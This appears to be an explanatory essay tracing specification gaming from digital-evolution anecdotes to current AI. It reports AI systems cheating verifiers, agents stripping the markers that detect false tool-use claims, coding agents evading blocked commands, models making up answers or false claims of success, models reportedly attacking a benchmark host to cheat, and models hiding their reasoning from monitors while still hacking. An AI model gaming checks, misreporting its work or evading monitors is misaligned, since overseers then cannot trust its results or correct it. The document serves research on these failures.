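The rest of the collection is about parallels with biology. Tom Ray's Tierra, from 1990, was a population of self-copying programs with no fitness function, so the programs had no set objective to game. Ray expected to spend years adjusting it, but a complex ecology appeared the first time it ran without crashing. Some programs lost the code for copying themselves and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. These parasites were shorter and took less time to copy, which helped them spread. Other programs evolved immunity, and some became hyperparasites, which captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves.

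Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida, another system of digital organisms, to study how complex features evolve. They focused on EQU, a function that checks whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. It evolved in about half of the populations, in a different form each time, and took between 17 and 43 instructions. Most surprisingly, several of the lineages that led to EQU had gone through harmful mutations, two of which halved fitness. These mutations made it possible for a later one to complete the function.

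The other biological stories also concern how evolution works:

- Cheney's soft robots evolved opposing muscle groups, like biceps and triceps.
- One of Peter Krcah's swimming creatures kept a tiny, useless fin, because his mutations could shrink body parts but never delete them.
- The useless code in bloated programs protected them, because a random change was then less likely to hit anything important.
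- A simulation called Aevol reproduced Drake's rule, a known relationship in which microbes with higher mutation rates have smaller genomes, although nobody had designed it to.
- Also in Aevol, genes for costly cooperation survived where they overlapped with essential genes, since most mutations that removed one would have damaged the other.
- Some Avida organisms doubled their genomes because a mutated copying loop ran past the end and copied everything again.

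The last of these relied on a software quirk, as many exploits do, but it didn't interfere with the researchers' goals.

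## How did AI safety researchers use the stories, and how far do they carry over to today's AI?

In the first preprint, Lehman and colleagues devote one paragraph to AI safety, which they call a "nascent" field. Its researchers worried about reward functions that look sensible but lead to bad outcomes. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the reward function serves the same purpose as a fitness function in evolution. Lehman and colleagues offer their stories as concrete examples of how hard it is to predict what an incentive will encourage. They also suggest that people who want to design safer rewards could practice with digital evolution. Practitioners develop better intuitions with experience, though even veterans get comical results from a new simulation.

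In the 2020 article, Lehman and colleagues drop the word "nascent" and name the problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking, and AI alignment in general. They treat "wire-heading" as another name for reward hacking, although many researchers use the term only for a system that takes control of its own reward signal.

Lehman and colleagues also advise practitioners to expect evolution to expose faults in a fitness function over several rounds, and to examine the experiment as an adversary would, looking for design choices that a candidate could exploit. They recommend watching simulated solutions regularly, which is how Krcah discovered that his jumpers were falling over. For real-world systems, they recommend careful supervision, especially where safety is at stake. In a separate 2019 paper, Lehman discussed how safety problems arise in evolutionary computation and what AI safety researchers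 could learn from the field.

### From the preprint to Krakovna's list

AI safety researchers took up the stories within weeks. An early forum post about the preprint, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, stressed that the stories described what existing agents already did, rather than theoretical arguments about a future superintelligence. On 2 April 2018, 24 days after the preprint appeared, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, announced a master list of examples that merged several existing lists (Krakovna, 2018, *Specification gaming examples in AI*). It began with 30 examples, and readers added 20 more through a public form. By April 2020 it had about 60, according to *Specification gaming*, a post on DeepMind's website (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020).

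An archived copy of Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Twelve credit the preprint, and two more (the stacked carbon atoms and the five-in-a-row player) name it as the original source. Together, these 14 make up a little under a quarter of the list. If all 14 were there from the start, they made up nearly half of the first 30 entries, but the copy doesn't show when Krakovna added each one.

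Three other entries on the list describe cases that are also in the article but came from other sources. Two people separately submitted the *Q\*bert* exploits. Thompson's circuit came from a blog post that Alex Irpan published in February 2018, so the story was already circulating among AI researchers before the preprint.

In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna limits the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", and leaves out solutions that are merely surprising. The list therefore omits the robot that walked on its elbows and the parasites in Tierra, though the early forum post had counted both as bad behaviour. Applying the rule still takes judgement. The list includes Thompson's circuit, even though Thompson wanted evolution to exploit the chip's physics, and omits the 20-metre lens and the programs that slept forever, which fit the definition.

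About two-fifths of the entries come from evolution, and most of the rest come from reinforcement learning. Some of the loopholes found by the two methods are nearly identical. Researchers who wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the arm turned the brick upside down. Krcah's falling poles had exploited the same flaw, because he scored the height of whichever block started lowest. Another reinforcement learning agent, which could alter its own body, grew very long legs and fell forward to its goal, much as Sims's creatures had. These pairs are good evidence that the loophole lies in the score and that different search methods will find it. Lehman and colleagues report a similar experience in biology, where the first rule of breeding proteins in the laboratory is "you get what you select for".

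### Gaming and tampering

Krakovna used the growing list to distinguish two problems. Reward gaming happens when the designer chooses the wrong reward. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it kept circling through the same ones and never finished the race. Reward tampering happens when the reward is implemented incorrectly, or is part of the environment, so the agent can affect it. Krakovna's example was the *Q\*bert* bug that made the platforms blink and the score soar.

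In the 2020 post, Krakovna and colleagues instead classify simulator bugs separately and use "tampering" only for cases where an agent interferes with the objective itself. For example, an advanced system might take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward to a high value, or a navigation system might nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach. By that definition, the *Q\*bert* exploit isn't tampering, because the network only played the game.

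When Krakovna first drew the distinction, she said there were no real examples of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because agents of the time could take too few kinds of action. GenProg's deletion of a file comes close, because the file was part of the scoring system. It also fits her explanation, because GenProg's candidates were ordinary programs that could do anything to the files they could access.

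Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator exploits are relevant to the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs. The underlying fault is a false assumption about the environment, and designers make those everywhere. For example, someone who sets an AI system to optimise traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. Later events support this argument. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests that OpenAI had set them.

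### Can researchers just close the loopholes?

Krakovna noticed that people who hear a single example tend to say you can just close the loophole. The article gives this response some support. The table sorts 18 exploits by what Lehman and colleagues report about a fix. It leaves out the robot arm that forced its gripper open because it isn't clear that the researchers wanted to prevent that behavior.

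| Outcome in the article | Exploits | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A fix worked, sometimes after several attempts | Sims's falling, twitching and self-colliding creatures; GenProg's empty list, deleted files and sleeping programs; the alternating food and poison; Ofria's organisms; Cheney's vibrating robots; the wall-climbers in NERO | 10 |
| A fix led to another exploit, and no working fix is reported | Krcah's jumpers; the carbon atoms | 2 |
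| No fix is reported | The thick lens; the rock layers; the five-in-a-row player; Feldt's aircraft brake; both *Q\*bert* exploits | 6 |

Researchers succeeded in ten of the twelve cases where they tried to fix a problem. But the count covers only loopholes that somebody noticed. Nobody could have submitted an unnoticed exploit as an anecdote, and it would have gone into a paper as an ordinary result.

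Krakovna answers that patching loopholes doesn't scale, which is easier to see with 50 examples than with one, because any single loophole looks obvious in hindsight. The examples show that competent people in dozens of projects failed to foresee how their objective could go wrong, but not that any single project has an endless supply of loopholes. Most of the examples come from unrelated experiments, and a one-line change might have fixed many of them. Krcah, Ofria and the carbon physicists provide better evidence for Krakovna's view, since each of them closed one loophole and promptly ran into another.

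The critics are right that people can usually repair a fault once they have seen it but, as Krakovna says, they seldom see it in advance. How much this matters depends on how much damage the first failure does. Sims lost some computing time when his creatures fell over, but a fault in a system already running hospitals or power grids could do harm before anyone fixed it.

Krakovna and colleagues add that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so an objective that was good enough for one system can fail for its successor. Rogero's examples from 2026 fit this. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some commands that its coding agents were using to look up answers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the agents tried others. Rogero also reports general agreement, however, that making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating.

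### When a language model writes the mutations

Some recent systems combine evolution with language models, which makes them the closest modern relatives of the programs in the collection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of one of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and scores each one automatically. A language model then rewrites some of the better programs to make the next generation. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to most of the problems and improved on several.

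Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in its verifiers, the programs that check and score its answers. Suppose a problem calls for a function that is positive everywhere, but the verifier checks it at only a thousand points. A function that dips below zero between those points would pass. The carbon physicists' energy model had the same kind of fault.

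They say preparation usually takes no more than a few hours per problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper about how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, however, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions. Both accounts can be true if the first set-up takes hours and later corrections take months. The paper's findings support both sides of the patching dispute, since the mathematicians got valid solutions but had to keep working on the specification.

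Jeff Clune, one of the collection's organisers, co-wrote *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that evolves AI coding agents. The system starts with a single agent, made up of a fixed language model and the software around it. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent uses its test results to rewrite its own software. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent.

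Zhang and colleagues also found "objective hacking". They had asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking code used to detect false claims. Such hacking was more common when the researchers didn't hide the checking functions from the agents.

That last finding points to a difference from the older stories. Krcah's mutations were random, whereas a language model can read its instructions and, unless someone hides it, the scoring code. It can therefore go straight to a loophole that random changes might take thousands of generations to reach, or never reach.

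### How often do current models do it?

The collection can't show how often any kind of system games its objective, but researchers have begun to measure this directly in language models. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, each with a deliberate loophole, for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They counted a response as gaming if it scored well but was something developers or users wouldn't want.

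In one setting, a model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model knows that a program will check only whether every answer is present and correctly formatted, and making up an answer counts as gaming. In another, a customer-service model has to give every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers measure whether it leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. Two settings use programming problems in which one test requires a wrong result, so only an incorrect program can pass every test.

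Every leading model they tested gamed its objective at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Companies have since released newer models, so this ranking may no longer hold.

The more lasting result is that training on a score seemed to make gaming more common, even on tasks that were probably not part of the training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on problems that reward step-by-step reasoning. In all four pairs the trained model gamed more, by between 32 and 170 per cent. These are relative increases, so a rise of 170 per cent would take a rate of 10 per cent to 27 per cent. On average, gaming rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and by 43 per cent in the others. Some of the increase may only reflect ability, because before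 this training the models had more trouble with the complicated settings and sometimes never got far enough to cheat.

When the researchers told models not to use the specific exploit, gaming fell to almost nothing in a setting where a model could reach its sales quota by recording invalid sales, but it fell much less on the programming problems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that real users couldn't give such precise instructions, because they wouldn't know every exploit in advance. Rogero cites a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the cheating rate was 80 per cent with or without a plain request not to cheat.

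Cheating rates vary widely with the task and with what researchers count as cheating. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of one coding test. The research group Transluce examined records of people's everyday work with coding agents and judged that nearly 2 per cent of sessions contained severe misconduct, such as serious false claims of success. It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero lists two studies that mostly found they do, each with one family of models as an exception, and a third that found the opposite. Rogero deserves credit for describing these results as mixed, since MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Rogero is more confident that the cheating has become more sophisticated.

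### What about intent?

Ofria's organisms, which stopped copying themselves when he tested them, especially appeal to people worried about deceptive AI. Luke Muehlhauser, an AI policy researcher, used them as a real-life example of a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well while it is weak or being watched and turns on people once it can get away with it. The organisms behaved differently under test, but they had no plan to deceive Ofria. The story shows that selecting on test results can produce good behaviour that is confined to the test. That is worrying in itself, but it isn't evidence that an AI system would plan to deceive people.

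*The many ways AIs behave badly* describes the five-in-a-row player as "deliberately crashing other agents". That wording implies intent, but the network only chose squares on a board, and evolution kept the versions that won.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers a kind of evidence they never had for evolved systems. In the setting with the empty file, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. Rogero quotes OpenAI models that wrote "Let's hack" during training, and cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 per cent of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Such text is much better evidence of something like intent than anything in the collection, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell whether trained models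 think about loopholes more or only write such thoughts down more often.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, argues that when a model passes a test by an unintended route, the result is unreliable because the model has violated the evaluator's intent, whatever its own intent was. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate and important issue.

Ofria's experiment also has a close parallel in how companies train models. To stop a model from cheating, researchers can have a second AI read its written reasoning and penalise it for any sign of a hack. Rogero reports that models trained this way can learn to hide their reasoning while they go on hacking. Ofria's filter similarly left him with organisms that were slow only in the test.
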